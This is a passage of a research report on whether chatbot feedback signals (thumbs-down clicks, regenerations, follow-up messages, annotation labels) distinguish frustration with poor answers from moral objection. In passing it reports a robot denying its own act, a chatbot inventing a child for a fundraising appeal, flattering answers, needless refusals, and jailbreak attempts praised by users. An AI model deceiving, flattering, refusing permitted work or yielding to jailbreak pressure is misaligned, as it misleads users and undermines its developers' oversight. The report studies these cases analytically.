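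After freezing a player, the robot either apologized or denied doing it. Players who heard it celebrate and then deny the act were the most vengeful, with 60% freezing it at the first chance, but their trust ratings in the final questionnaire did not differ significantly from those of any other group. Sebo and colleagues suggest that the revenge was an immediate reaction and the ratings a more considered one. Feedback clicked seconds after reading an AI system's answer is probably closer to the revenge.

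Their choice of apology and denial followed a 2004 experiment by Kim and others, which they summarize. People acting as hiring managers watched an interview with an accountant accused of filing a wrong tax return, either out of ignorance or on purpose. They trusted the ignorant accountant more after an apology and the dishonest one more after a denial. The usual explanation is that people infer little about someone's skill from one mistake but a lot about their character from one act of cheating, so apologizing for cheating confirms that the person is dishonest.

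Sebo and colleagues found clear evidence for only half of this pattern. When the robot blamed a mistake, people trusted it more after an apology than after a denial (3.5 against 2.7 on a seven-point scale). When it had celebrated, the advantage of a denial was not statistically significant. Kox and colleagues note that other experiments with machines have found the reverse of Kim's pattern.

Competence failures have a more dependable remedy, which is to fix the problem. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026), a study of social chatbots, cites work in which visibly improving a system's behavior raised trust above its starting level. Apologies, denials, explanations and promises did not fully restore trust after repeated violations. Fixing the problem suits a frustrated user, but not someone who objects to the task itself.

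In nearly all these experiments, the participant is the one who loses points or money, or walks toward the explosive. Given Batson's work, any anger is therefore likely to be at least partly personal, and the experiments provide little evidence about users who object on behalf of someone else, such as the restaurant owner's rival. The airport story in the Malle and Ullman test comes closer to that case, but its readers only gave ratings.

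### Emotions, humanlike machines and language models

The limited evidence suggests that people react more strongly when machines fail than when they do wrong, so developers may not be able to treat a strong reaction as a sign of moral objection. In *Affective Responses to Trust Violations in a Human-Autonomy Teaming Context*, Alarcon, Lyons and colleagues (2024) found that ability violations had stronger effects on negative feelings than integrity violations did. Ability violations also reduced positive feelings more when the partner was a robot, while integrity and benevolence violations reduced them more when the partner was human. People apparently expect machines to work and are less hurt when they cheat.

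People may react differently to a machine's lapses when it behaves in a more humanlike way. George Mason University's *When a robot breaks your trust, your brain knows it* reports an experiment in which fifty men spent about two and a half hours with Pepper, a humanoid robot that began to interrupt them, reason illogically and wander off topic. One version of Pepper nodded, gestured and made eye contact, while the other stayed still and spoke the same words. Trust fell faster with the expressive version, and activity rose in brain regions associated with social reasoning. The researchers suggest that participants took the lapses as interpersonal violations rather than technical faults. But both versions made the same social mistakes, so the experiment doesn't show how the men would have reacted to a plain malfunction.

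No experiment with language models has yet held the user's loss constant while varying whether failure or wrongdoing caused it. The closest evidence concerns what builds trust. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026) varied models' competence and warmth over three levels each. Moving from the lowest level to the highest raised trust ratings by about 2.3 points for competence and 0.6 for warmth. Most of the gain from competence came between the lowest and middle levels. Warmth is a poor stand-in for morality, since a friendly model can deceive people, but the result suggests that an overall judgment of a chatbot will mainly reflect how well it works.

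### What a thumbs-down would pick up

The closest laboratory equivalents of a thumbs-down are measures that combine all of a participant's reactions, such as the money lent in the maze game or the item in Kox's questionnaire on whether participants would take the same guide on another mission. Participants liked the guide who made a choice significantly less than the one who made an error, but their willingness to take the guide again averaged 2.5 and 3.0 out of 5, a difference that was not statistically significant. The half-point difference may be real, with 44 participants too few to confirm it. Even so, the averages are far too close to infer from one participant's answer which explanation that person had heard.

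Developers have reason to ask separate questions, because people's answers then give more information. But they should expect judgments of ability to affect judgments of integrity. The lenders in the maze game rated the two separately, and still gave lower integrity ratings to a runner whose only fault was running badly. Similarly, some users who tick a box for dishonesty will actually be annoyed about a wrong answer.

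## Annotation studies of whether raters keep the two apart

In decoupled annotation, developers ask raters to judge helpfulness and harm separately instead of giving one overall preference. If raters asked for a single preference weigh the two criteria differently, they should agree with each other less than raters who judge each criterion separately.

### One question or two

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) tried both arrangements while developing a method that trains separate models of helpfulness and harm. An annotation firm recruited about 200 candidates, and the researchers kept the 70 who matched at least 90% of an answer key. These raters judged answers from Alpaca-7B, a small open model, to prompts that came mostly from publicly available safety datasets.

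In the two-question version, raters first checked each answer against 14 categories of harm, from hate speech to animal abuse, and marked it safe only if it posed no risk in any category. They then ranked the answers to each prompt once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, treating the two as independent. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a thorough answer should rank higher for helpfulness and a refusal higher for harmlessness. In the one-question version, raters gave a single overall preference.

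Raters agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, but only 61.65% on the overall preference. These gaps are larger than they look, because two people who guess will agree half the time. Raters achieved 38% of the possible improvement over guessing on helpfulness, 33% on safety and 23% on the overall preference.

The drop is about what one would expect if raters given a single question each picked their own criterion. Suppose each rater chooses helpfulness or safety with equal probability. Two raters who choose the same criterion then agree about 68% of the time. The overall rate would fall to 61.65% if two raters who choose different criteria agreed about 56% of the time, which is plausible for criteria that sometimes conflict.

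A vaguer question would also lower agreement, even if no rater considered harm, because "better overall" leaves raters to decide how much length, tone and accuracy should count. Researchers could test this by checking whether the extra disagreement falls on pairs where one answer is more helpful and the other is safer. An average over all pairs can't show that. The gap is therefore consistent with raters confusing performance with acceptability, but doesn't establish that they do.

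The quality checks are consistent with this. The researchers approved at least 90% of the sampled judgments when raters answered two questions, and fewer than 80% when raters gave one preference. However, they accepted a two-question batch only if it reached 90%, so the higher figure partly reflects the rejection of batches that fell short.

*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a larger dataset from an overlapping team, gives more reason for caution. Its raters followed the same two-question procedure and made about 360,000 comparisons on each criterion. They agreed 62.39% of the time on helpfulness and 60.91% on harmlessness, which is no real improvement on the agreement among Dai's raters when they were asked one question. The answers came from the same small model and the prompts were similar, so agreement can evidently vary between two similar projects by about as much as it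 varied between asking one question and asking two.

The raters for *BeaverTails* agreed much more often on whether an answer was safe at all, 81.68% of the time. They labeled a little over half of the answers unsafe, so guessing would again have produced about 50% agreement. People apparently find it easier to judge whether an answer is unsafe than which of two answers is worse. The procedure already placed every safe answer above every unsafe one, so raters had to rely on their own judgment mainly when both answers were safe or both were unsafe. The difference in agreement favors asking about moral objections one answer at a time.

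Raters also needed training to keep the criteria apart. In early consultations, Dai and colleagues found that crowdworkers could have trouble understanding artificially separated dimensions, so the researchers wrote two guides with examples and explanations. Chatbot users get no such guide, so they would probably mix the criteria more.

### When the instructions choose the criterion

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected its helpful and harmless data. Workers chatted with a model, saw two replies at each turn and chose one to continue with. For the helpfulness data, they asked for advice or help with a task and picked the more helpful and honest reply. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke bad behavior and picked the more harmful reply. They answered only one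 question about each pair, and one can usually tell from the type of prompt which question it was. The first collection produced 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harm comparisons, and later rounds added 74,000 helpfulness comparisons and 2,000 harm comparisons.

Reward models trained mainly on either the helpfulness set or the harmlessness set did much worse than chance on the other. If the two qualities were unrelated, the models would have been right about half the time, so a much lower score means they tended to rate the wrong reply higher. When a worker asks for help with a bank robbery, for example, the more helpful reply is usually the more harmful one, so a model trained to reward helpfulness gives it the higher score.

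The workers' choices therefore depended on which question they were given, which is good evidence that people can apply either criterion when asked. It is weaker evidence that they can apply both to the same reply, because no worker was asked to do that.

Naming the criterion didn't produce close agreement either. Workers and Anthropic researchers agreed on about 63% of roughly 320 test comparisons. Bai and colleagues had deliberately let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and had not selected workers for agreement. They suspected the sample was unrepresentative, since their reward models scored several points lower on it than on other test data.

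*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* suggests that a single word may not be enough, because one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable. Each rater could give the same answers if asked again, so a consistency check would not reveal the difference. Other raters are inconsistent. In the paper's analysis of two feedback datasets, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts.

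Instructions also determine whether a moral objection is recorded as poor performance or as harm. Anthropic told its workers that "lying isn't helpful" and that they should reward only replies that were both helpful and honest. A worker who rejected the charity's fundraising email because of the invented child would have lowered its helpfulness score. Under the *Safe RLHF* scheme, the same objection would belong under harm, because one of the 14 categories covers lying and cheating.

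Many lies probably went unrecorded in Anthropic's data. The researchers did not expect workers to check facts, and workers often preferred replies with broken web links. People can't object to a deception they haven't noticed, so they may mistake a dishonest answer for a good one.

### Separate ratings without guidelines

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) records how people rate AI responses when nobody tells them what a good response is. The study recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, most of whom then talked with some of 21 language models. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". After the conversation, participants rated the answer they had liked best on seven qualities: fit with their values, fluency, factuality, safety, diversity of viewpoints, creativity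 and helpfulness. They then rated how much each quality had influenced their choice.

Ratings of fluency, factuality and helpfulness correlated strongly with one another. For qualities other than safety, people who rated an answer highly on a quality also tended to say that it had influenced their choice. This link was much weaker for safety. Kirk and colleagues infer that being safer may do little to get a model chosen.

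The averages support this. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, reanalyzed the dataset and report these figures among others:

| Quality | How well the chosen answer did (out of 100) | How much it influenced the choice (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 81.6 | 82.6 |
| Factuality | 79.2 | 79.4 |
| Safety | 85.1 | 72.1 |
| Fit with own values | 74.2 | 67.0 |

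People rated performance on safety highest of all seven qualities, but gave safety less weight than helpfulness or factuality. This may be because most answers seemed safe enough, so safety rarely determined which answer people preferred. It might matter a lot when an answer is plainly unsafe.

Kirk and colleagues calculated the correlations from each participant's average ratings. If some participants push every slider to the right and others keep every slider low, the averages for all seven qualities will correlate. Part of the cluster could therefore come from differences in how generous or strict raters are, rather than from how they judge a particular answer.

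Chen and colleagues instead averaged the ratings that each model received on each of seven qualities. These averages were strongly correlated, so a model rated highly on one quality tended to be rated highly on the others. This could be a halo effect, in which a good overall impression raises every specific rating, or some models may actually have been better at most things.

Participants still distinguished the qualities to some extent. Those who said that a quality mattered relatively more to them gave higher scores to models that other participants had rated well on that quality. The average coefficient for this link was 0.93, and it fell to about zero (−0.06) when the researchers paired each priority with the wrong quality, such as a concern for safety with ratings of creativity. Detecting this pattern took more than a thousand participants, and a developer would have trouble seeing it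 in one person's seven sliders.

The text of the answers also suggests that performance affects judgments of safety. Cautious phrases, such as advice to consult a professional, had almost no relation to how safe people considered an answer. Of the text features, coherence had the closest link to perceived safety, where a coherent answer is one that doesn't break off mid-sentence, invent the user's next message or repeat itself. The link was very weak, at 0.04 on a scale where 1 is a perfect relation, but it fits the maze experiment, in which poor performance lowered ratings of integrity.

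A more basic problem with using PRISM to study complaints is that participants rated the seven qualities only for the answer they liked best. One person may have moved the slider close to "Terrible" because an answer was cut off, and another because it was bigoted. The dataset records a low score for both, and researchers can tell the reasons apart only if the participants mentioned them in their written comments.

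### Emotion labels

Researchers can also look for the reason by labeling the emotion in what people write. For *GoEmotions*, Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues (2020) had 82 raters, all native English speakers from India, label about 58,000 Reddit comments with 27 emotions. At least three raters read each comment, without seeing who wrote it or in which forum, and could choose several emotions. The researchers then trained the language model BERT to predict the labels.

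The table gives the results for the labels closest to a complaint, and includes the gratitude label for comparison. Rater correlation measures how well each rater's judgments matched the average of the others. Kappa measures agreement between pairs of ratings, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Precision is the share of the classifier's labels that were right, recall is the share of correct labels that it found, and F1 combines the two.

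| Label | Rater correlation | Kappa | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annoyance | 0.193 | 0.192 | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.34 |
| Anger | 0.207 | 0.307 | 0.36 | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| Disapproval | 0.274 | 0.234 | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Disgust | 0.192 | 0.241 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| Disappointment | 0.186 | 0.184 | 0.19 | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| Gratitude | 0.645 | 0.749 | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.86 |

Raters agreed on the negative labels only slightly more than expected by chance. When the classifier labeled a comment as annoyed, it was wrong about three-quarters of the time. Newer language models may do better, but researchers would still be scoring them against labels on which people agree only modestly.

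Although agreement was low, a statistical analysis of the ratings found that each of the 27 emotions carried some information that raters shared and that the other labels did not capture. Annoyance and anger were still strongly correlated. When Demszky and colleagues merged the labels into a few broad groups, they put annoyance, anger and disapproval under anger.

Raters could agree perfectly on these labels and still not separate frustration from moral objection, because the definitions don't mention the reason for the emotion. Annoyance is defined as mild anger, so it differs from anger in strength. Disapproval means "having or expressing an unfavorable opinion", and the words most typical of it include "not", "disagree" and "nope", so the label covers complaints about both errors and lies. Disgust covers a reaction to something "unpleasant or offensive", which could be clumsy prose or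 cruelty.

The label closest to task frustration is disappointment, defined as sadness or displeasure when hopes or expectations are not met. It has the lowest rater agreement and the lowest classifier scores in the table. The set has no comparable label for moral objection.

### Why raters choose neighboring emotions

Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli (2026), in *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation*, looked for patterns in who chose which label. They used the individual ratings behind *GoEmotions*, the BRIGHTER collection, and three annotators' labels for 1,677 passages of Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*.

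Some disagreement came from overlapping emotions. When one of the Hemingway annotators chose anger, another was about 2.4 times as likely as usual to choose disgust. Both labels can suit a hostile passage, so a project that makes annotators pick one will record a disagreement where there may be hardly any.

Raters also used the labels differently. Most *GoEmotions* raters chose about as many labels as others who read the same comments, but one chose almost two more per comment. After adjusting for this, Öhman and colleagues still found that some raters tended to apply anger and annoyance together while others kept them apart. Whether a comment is labeled "angry" or "annoyed" can therefore depend partly on who read it.

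Missing labels can look like disagreement too. One Hemingway annotator labeled only 184 passages and left most of the others blank. This annotator's agreement with the other two looked very poor on the full text, but it rose about fivefold when the researchers counted only the passages the annotator had labeled. Those passages may also have been easier, since the other two annotators agreed with each other more on them too.

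Once a project adds up the votes, these causes are hard to recover. To adapt an example from Öhman and colleagues, suppose three raters read a user's message and the totals are two votes for annoyance and one for disgust. One rater may have chosen both labels, another only annoyance, and the third may have seen no emotion. The totals would be the same if two raters chose annoyance and the third chose disgust. In the first case, one rater thought the user had both reactions, while in the second, the raters disagreed about which reaction it was.

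Öhman and colleagues report these patterns in the records but do not claim to have shown what caused any particular disagreement. They expect labels for offensiveness and moral judgment to have the same problem.

### Harm labels and users' objections

The datasets that come closest to measuring acceptability mostly record harm as judged by paid raters following a research team's instructions, which differs from a user's own moral objection. Dai's raters kept their jobs by matching the researchers' judgments, so high agreement shows that they had learned a standard, not that they would have objected without it. A rater can also tick one of the 14 categories, "Controversial Topics, Politics", for a discussion of an election without thinking that anyone has done wrong.

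Of the 14 categories, "Non-Violent Unethical Behavior" is the closest to a moral label. It covers wrong conduct such as lying or cheating, and the invented child would fit it well. But Ji and colleagues found that raters often applied it to the same exchanges as the violence category, which also covers detailed instructions for crimes. Raters also judged the question and answer together, so a tick may reflect disapproval of what the user wanted to do as well as what the system did.

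Paid raters are also in a different position from users. The workers who produced Anthropic's harm comparisons wrote provocations and picked the worse reply because that was their task. They may have been appalled by the reply or pleased to have found a weakness. Since they had no real use for the reply, they did not have to weigh an objection against something they wanted, unlike the charity worker.

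PRISM's participants were closer to ordinary users, since they wrote their own messages and judged the answers by their own standards. The closest question to moral objection was whether an answer reflected their values, but people can think an answer doesn't reflect their values without thinking it morally wrong. When participants could talk about anything they liked, they marked values as not applicable to their choice in 21% of conversations, compared with about 1% for helpfulness, so a moral question asked after every chat would often get no meaningful answer.

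Some PRISM participants objected to the safety measures themselves. One wrote, "I don't want to feel the devs judging me", when asked before the conversations what else mattered in an AI model. Under most harm guidelines, a polite refusal with a short lecture would count as safe, but this participant would probably object to it.

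## What thumbs-down clicks, regenerations and follow-up messages record

Unlike paid raters, who answer the question a research team gives them, users decide for themselves whether and how to complain. They can click an icon, ask for another answer, write back, complain to someone else or leave. A developer who counts complaints therefore needs to know which of these responses frustrated users tend to choose, and which ones moral objectors do.

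### Complaints that bypass the thumbs

The best evidence on the buttons comes from Frik and colleagues, who interviewed 13 eBay users as they tried a prototype feedback form, each with an imagined problem to report. Some of those with a more serious problem skipped the thumbs buttons, especially if they thought the buttons were a simple vote and didn't expect a form to follow. Some searched the menus for a link to customer support, and others wanted to raise the problem with the chatbot itself.

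Some participants who thought they had a technical problem did the same. So people may have gone elsewhere because they wanted someone to deal with the problem, not because the problem was moral. A company's separate queue of reports will probably contain crashes as well as objections. Frik and colleagues recommend keeping the thumbs and adding a "Report a problem" option for bugs, harmful content and legal concerns. That should catch more objections, but it also mixes them with bug reports again unless the form asks users which kind of problem they are reporting.

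Moral objections can be missing from thumbs-down data as well as mixed in with frustration. Asking everyone who clicks thumbs-down for a reason would separate the two, but it would miss people who object without clicking. Suppose 900 users are frustrated with an answer and 100 object to one. If 20% of the frustrated users click thumbs-down and only 5% of the objectors do, the company receives 180 clicks from frustration and 5 from objection. Even if everyone who clicks gives a truthful reason, objections will appear to make up less than 3% of complaints, when they actually make up 10%. To correct the figure, the company would have to find out how many people object without clicking, for instance by questioning a random sample of users.

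The numbers in that example are invented. The problems in the interviews were also invented, and people who imagine an offensive answer for a researcher may search more patiently for the right form than people who have just received one. In ordinary use, some of the participants who skipped the thumbs buttons might have given up looking for the form.

The target of a thumbs-up or thumbs-down is also unclear. Even when a feature produced a single item, participants disagreed on whether the thumbs were for rating that item or the feature as a whole. A seller who thinks machines should not write product descriptions might give a thumbs-down to a description that has no faults.

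### The menu of reasons

Many products follow a thumbs-down with a list of preset reasons, which could sort the complaints companies receive. Frik and colleagues inspected these menus in products including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Meta AI. All the menus covered performance, but only some covered harm. Some of those offered only one or two options for harm, or placed them below the top level, where users had to look for them. The researchers point out that if the form doesn't mention such problems, users may not realize the company wants to hear about them.

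The wording of feedback options also matters. Menus in the review included labels such as "being lazy" and "overactive refusal". People can use the second to report a needless refusal if they recognize the phrase. The researchers also warn that hover text reading "Helpful" and "Not helpful" can steer people toward thinking about usefulness before they see any menu.

The eBay prototype offered eight reasons, several about harm. Participants who chose "Stereotyping or bias" or "Harmful or unsafe" also chose "Offensive or inappropriate", and many took "unsafe" to mean physically dangerous. Frik and colleagues therefore suggest merging the three options into two, "Offensive or biased" and "Inappropriate or harmful". A developer who only wants to separate objections from frustration loses nothing by merging them, since all three options are objections.

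Complaints about dishonesty are harder to classify. The prototype used "Inaccurate or unrealistic" for a range of problems with text and images, and many participants thought "misleading" was a clearer and more important label than "unrealistic". A charity worker who considers the invented child a lie would probably choose "misleading", but so would a buyer who read the wrong screen size in a product description and doesn't suspect anyone of deceit. The label would therefore cover both moral objections and complaints about accuracy.

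Some existing menus accept only one reason, so a parent who is both frustrated and appalled that a chatbot gave an adult dose for a toddler has to pick one. The prototype allowed several choices, but most participants were unsure of this or assumed they could choose only one. A single tick may therefore mark the complaint that came first on the list, or the one that seemed more likely to get a response.

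### What ChatGPT users said they were doing

In *Constraining Participation*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023 about feedback they had actually given. They recruited through social media, online forums and a paid research panel. Of the respondents, 76% had used the thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons and 29% (152 people) had written a comment. These are not rates for users in general, because they sought people who had given feedback and the sample leans toward young men and people interested in AI.

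The 152 people who had written comments chose their motives from a list. A motive scored one point each time someone selected it, and two more if it was that person's main motive.

| Motive for writing a comment | Points |
|---|---|
| Contributing to AI development | 159 |
| Commenting on a particular use | 94 |
| Reporting a bug or other technical fault | 74 |
| Proposing a feature or improvement | 73 |
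| Raising a social or ethical concern | 32 |
| Other | 15 |

Social and ethical concerns received 7% of the points, the lowest share of any named motive. Cooper and Zafiroglu conclude that the design of the feedback features encourages comments about performance. That may be right, but the survey had no comparison group using a different form, and users may simply have had more trouble with performance. The form at the time also had checkboxes based on the aim that a model should be helpful, honest and harmless, so people who wanted to report harm could do so.

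The motives also don't match the two complaints neatly. Someone may report a racist joke "to contribute to AI development", the most popular answer on the list. And the question was about concerns with ChatGPT, which could include its effect on jobs or schools. So 7% is a poor estimate of how many comments were moral objections, although it is consistent with most people seeing the comment box as a place to help fix a product.

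When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, it asked for feedback on harmful outputs and ran a competition, with prizes of $500 in credits, for people who helped it identify risks. Entries went through a separate online form, so the company collected some of its most relevant reports of harm outside the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

### Who complains, and where

Of the 78 people in the survey who had not reported using any of ChatGPT's feedback features, 27 said they didn't know about the option. Another 21 lacked the time or interest, and 17 were satisfied. Only one was dissatisfied and thought feedback would change nothing. A lack of feedback is therefore a poor measure of satisfaction, since most of these people had another reason for not giving it.

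Interviews in *Feedback by Design* (2026) connect this silence to something close to a moral objection. One participant, P12, said that ChatGPT "just tells me what I want to hear, and that makes me uncomfortable", but hadn't known that it was possible to give feedback. The researchers' notes on both points also list P13 and P14. All the inexperienced users in the study tended to abandon conversations that went badly. P12's discomfort may have been moral, or it may have been a worry that flattering answers are unreliable, but developers couldn't have learned of it from a log of clicks in either case.

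People who give feedback tend to know the product well. In the ChatGPT survey, daily users were more likely than others to have used the thumbs buttons, and people who had worked with AI tools before were more likely to have written comments, though both associations were weak. About a fifth of respondents had also given feedback about ChatGPT elsewhere, most often on Twitter (now X), followed by Facebook, Reddit and Discord. Only ten people had contacted OpenAI directly. The survey doesn't show whether complaints on these other channels were more often moral, though someone who wants others to know that a company has done wrong has an obvious reason to post publicly.

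Cooper and Zafiroglu also note that only a person who has prompted the system can rate its answer, a limit that better wording can't remove. That excludes the restaurant owner's rival and any customers who believe the fake review. ChatGPT's users in 2023 also couldn't revise their feedback after sending it, so if the owner clicked thumbs-up and felt ashamed a week later, the thumbs-up stayed. People usually feel frustrated with a bad answer at once, but they may object to one only after learning that it was false or that it hurt someone.

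### Regenerations

Pressing the button for another answer takes even less effort than rating one, and it helps the user whether or not the company reads the data. It also has more possible meanings. Imagine four people who press it:

- a novelist who liked the first opening line and wants five more to choose from;
- a student whose code didn't run;
- the woman who asked about wine and her antidepressant and received a refusal;
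- the charity worker, hoping for a draft without the invented child.

A developer who treats every regeneration as a rejection of the first answer will count four failures. But the novelist had no complaint, and the student and the woman were both frustrated, though the woman may also have thought the refusal was wrong. Only the charity worker objected to what the system had written, and regenerating was a poor way to express that, since the next draft answers the same prompt and may well invent another child. Somebody who objects to the task itself has no reason to regenerate the answer. Regenerations are therefore likely to overrepresent frustration even more than thumbs-down clicks do.

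In May 2023, when users regenerated an answer, ChatGPT asked them whether the new one was better, worse or the same. This removes some of the ambiguity, because the novelist can choose "same". In Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey, 63% of respondents had answered the question at some time, and almost half of those answered it at least about half the times they regenerated.

But a click on "better" still doesn't record the user's reason. If the chatbot refuses the woman's question and then answers it on the second attempt, she will presumably click "better". So will a person who asked for a threatening letter to an ex-partner and got it on the second attempt. Both records show only that the user preferred an answer to a refusal. Someone has to read the prompts to see that refusing the woman's question was a mistake and refusing to write the letter was not.

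### Follow-up messages

Follow-up messages give researchers text to analyze. In *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) looked for feedback that people volunteer during a conversation. One of them read the first 300 conversations with more than one exchange in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chats with 25 language models. After excluding some, the researcher found 101 pieces of feedback in 77 of the remaining 223.

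They sorted the feedback into one positive category and the four negative ones that *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* later adopted. The last column below gives replies to the fundraising email, invented for this report to show where an objection would go.

| Category | Cases | A reply from someone who objects to the invented child |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats or rephrases the request | 37 | "Write an appeal using only real families." |
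| Points out an error and corrects it | 18 | "No, don't make up a child. Use the figures I gave you." |
| Points out an error without correcting it | 13 | "That's wrong." |
| Asks for clarification | 24 | "Is this child real?" |
| Positive | 9 | None |

Neither study has a category for moral objection, but an objection could be coded under any of the four negative categories. The scheme records what the user does next, so it doesn't separate complaints by reason. The clearest example is "That's wrong," which can mean that a statement is false or that an act is immoral.

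This follows from the origin of the categories, which Don-Yehiya and colleagues adapted from earlier work on how people respond to a dialogue system's errors. They wanted labels that a reader could assign from the text with little interpretation. Their instructions to the language model that later did the sorting describe the negative categories as responses to errors by the assistant. This is a reasonable way to find material for improving answers, but it assumes that the system was trying to do the right thing and failed.

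The manual sample is also limited because the researchers excluded conversations that were not in English or were offensive or unsettling. They had good reason to spare their annotators, but a user is more likely to be appalled in an unsettling conversation than in an ordinary one. Even relabeling the 101 cases therefore wouldn't show how rare moral objections are.

Automatic sorting recovers some of this feedback but misses a good deal. On the same conversations, the language model flagged 134 pieces of text, of which 58 matched the manual annotation. It never used the category for pointing out an error without correcting it, where a protest with no correction would belong. Don-Yehiya and colleagues applied the model to the whole collection and obtained about 174,000 pieces of feedback. A set that large could contain thousands of examples of even a rare kind of complaint, but the labels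 would not help a developer find them.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest that if the answer to a rephrased request is better than the original answer, a developer can treat the pair as preference data. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* tested a similar assumption, that answers improve after negative feedback in general, by using a reward model to compare the answers before and after a complaint. When the reward model was given both the original request and the complaint, the later answer scored higher only 58% of the time in the LMSYS data and 74% of the time in WildChat, a collection of chats with OpenAI's GPT models. When it was given only the original request, the later LMSYS answer scored higher 25% of the time.

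The assumption is even riskier after a refusal. If a user rewords a question until the system answers, the result is a preference pair in which the answer is marked as better than the refusal, whatever the question was.

### Refusals and praise in the logs

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* found that refusals were about as common in turns that drew negative feedback as in turns that drew positive feedback or were chosen at random. The study sampled 1,000 turns of each kind from both LMSYS and WildChat, and grouped the models' responses by similarity to find the refusals. They made up about 2.5% of responses in LMSYS and fewer than 1% in WildChat, with little variation between the three kinds of turn in either collection. If users whose requests were refused had given much of the negative feedback, refusals should have been more common before it.

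The researchers conclude that users generally complain about unsatisfactory answers and not about refusals. The first half is well supported, because refusals were so rare that they could explain only a small part of the complaints even if every refusal had drawn one. The evidence that refusals are no more likely than other responses to draw complaints is weaker. If refusals preceded 2% of complaints in WildChat and 1% of random messages, the samples would contain about 20 and 10 of them, a gap that chance could produce. The samples also came from an automatic classifier, and a check against hand-labeled conversations found that about four in ten of the messages it flagged were not feedback. Such errors make the three groups look more alike than they are.

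Refusals are also hard to identify consistently. In *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026), annotators agreed 94% of the time on whether the system had refused or declined, but mostly because they agreed that it hadn't. Kappa, which corrects for this, was only 0.26 for refusals, 0.16 for implicit refusals, and 0.78 for plain malfunctions.

Refusals are more prominent in surveys than in logs. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), 170 users of chat assistants described their frustrations in their own words, and the two leading complaints were hallucination and censorship. This need not conflict with the logs, because people describe the frustrations they remember, and one insulting refusal may be more memorable than many dull answers. Users who leave after a refusal also write no follow-up message for a log study to count. The survey recorded all these complaints as frustrations, but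 "censorship" is a loaded word, which suggests that some users thought the refusals were wrong as well as inconvenient.

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* used an automatic toxicity score and found that, in both collections, prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than random ones. When the researchers read examples, they found users praising the model for not refusing improper requests, as in the restaurant owner example.

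In LMSYS, many of the prompts that drew positive feedback were attempts at jailbreaking, which means getting a model to ignore its safety training. Users gave this praise to encourage the model to go further, not because they were satisfied. In WildChat, positive feedback tended to follow clear, demanding prompts that the model had answered well. This difference probably arose because people came to the LMSYS site to test models, whereas WildChat's users more often had work to do. A developer could therefore get quite different results by learning from praise on one service rather than the other.

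### Friction in a quarter of a million conversations

Researchers can also search conversations for obstacles instead of complaints. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 249,834 conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot website, between April 25 and May 9, 2026. The Stanford researchers wrote questions, which Anthropic ran through Clio, its tool for studying usage privately, and a language model answered them for each conversation. The researchers never saw the conversations themselves, only totals and descriptions of groups of conversations.

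They define friction as any event that impedes or slows a user's progress toward a goal. This is almost the definition of what causes task frustration, and by this measure the causes are everywhere, since 49.7% of conversations contained some friction. Where it came from breaks down as follows:

| Source of friction | Share of conversations with friction |
|---|---|
| The user was vague and the model misread the request | 42.0% |
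| The model lacked the ability | 28.5% |
| The user's request was underspecified | 18.8% |
| The model made something up | 8.3% |
| Other causes on the model's side | 1.8% |
| The user had adversarial intent | 0.6% |

A moral objection has no obvious place here. A user who got the email they asked for, and then noticed the invented child, might have made all the progress they wanted. If the classifier detected the user's protest, it would probably attribute it to the model making something up, which counts as a fault in performance. The instructions for detecting friction also mention "misalignment" between the user and Claude, so some objections may have entered the total. But the percentages divide friction by who caused it, and the only row that suggests a conflict of values attributes it to the user. We can't tell from them whether anyone thought the system had behaved badly.

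A conversation can also contain friction and still end well for the user. In 78.7% of the conversations with friction, users took active steps to get past it, and these often worked. The difficulty led to clarification, learning or a better result in 81.5% of the conversations where users challenged the model's reasoning, and in 76.8% of those where they corrected a factual error. The schemes for follow-up messages would record both kinds of message as negative feedback. They may well be negative about the answer, but many of these users presumably got what they came for.

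Some of the emotion in these conversations was a tactic. One group of users, whose size the paper doesn't give, responded to refusals with urgency, emotional stakes, social pressure or claims of authority. A user who writes that it is cruel to withhold an answer may mean it, or may have learned that such messages work. Praise from jailbreakers may also be sincere or tactical. If the message is a tactic, a developer who reads it as sincere will misjudge what the user thought of the response.

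Open anger was rare. The classifier rated the user's tone as rude in 0.9% of all conversations and as blunt (terse commands with no softening) in 81.5%. Even if every rude conversation had contained friction, fewer than 2% of the conversations with friction would have been rude. Perhaps a third of US chatbot users have sworn at or insulted a chatbot, but evidently not often. A system that recorded complaints only when users were angry would miss nearly all of the obstacles they meet, as well as any objection they expressed calmly.

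These figures depend on a classifier that the researchers could test only lightly. They refined each question on ten WildChat conversations until the classifier's labels matched their own on all ten, but they had no way to check the results on Claude.ai itself. They also couldn't see when a user gave up on one chat and started another, or left for good. Differences as large as 49.7% versus 0.9% should hold up despite a fair amount of error, but the smaller differences in the table may not.

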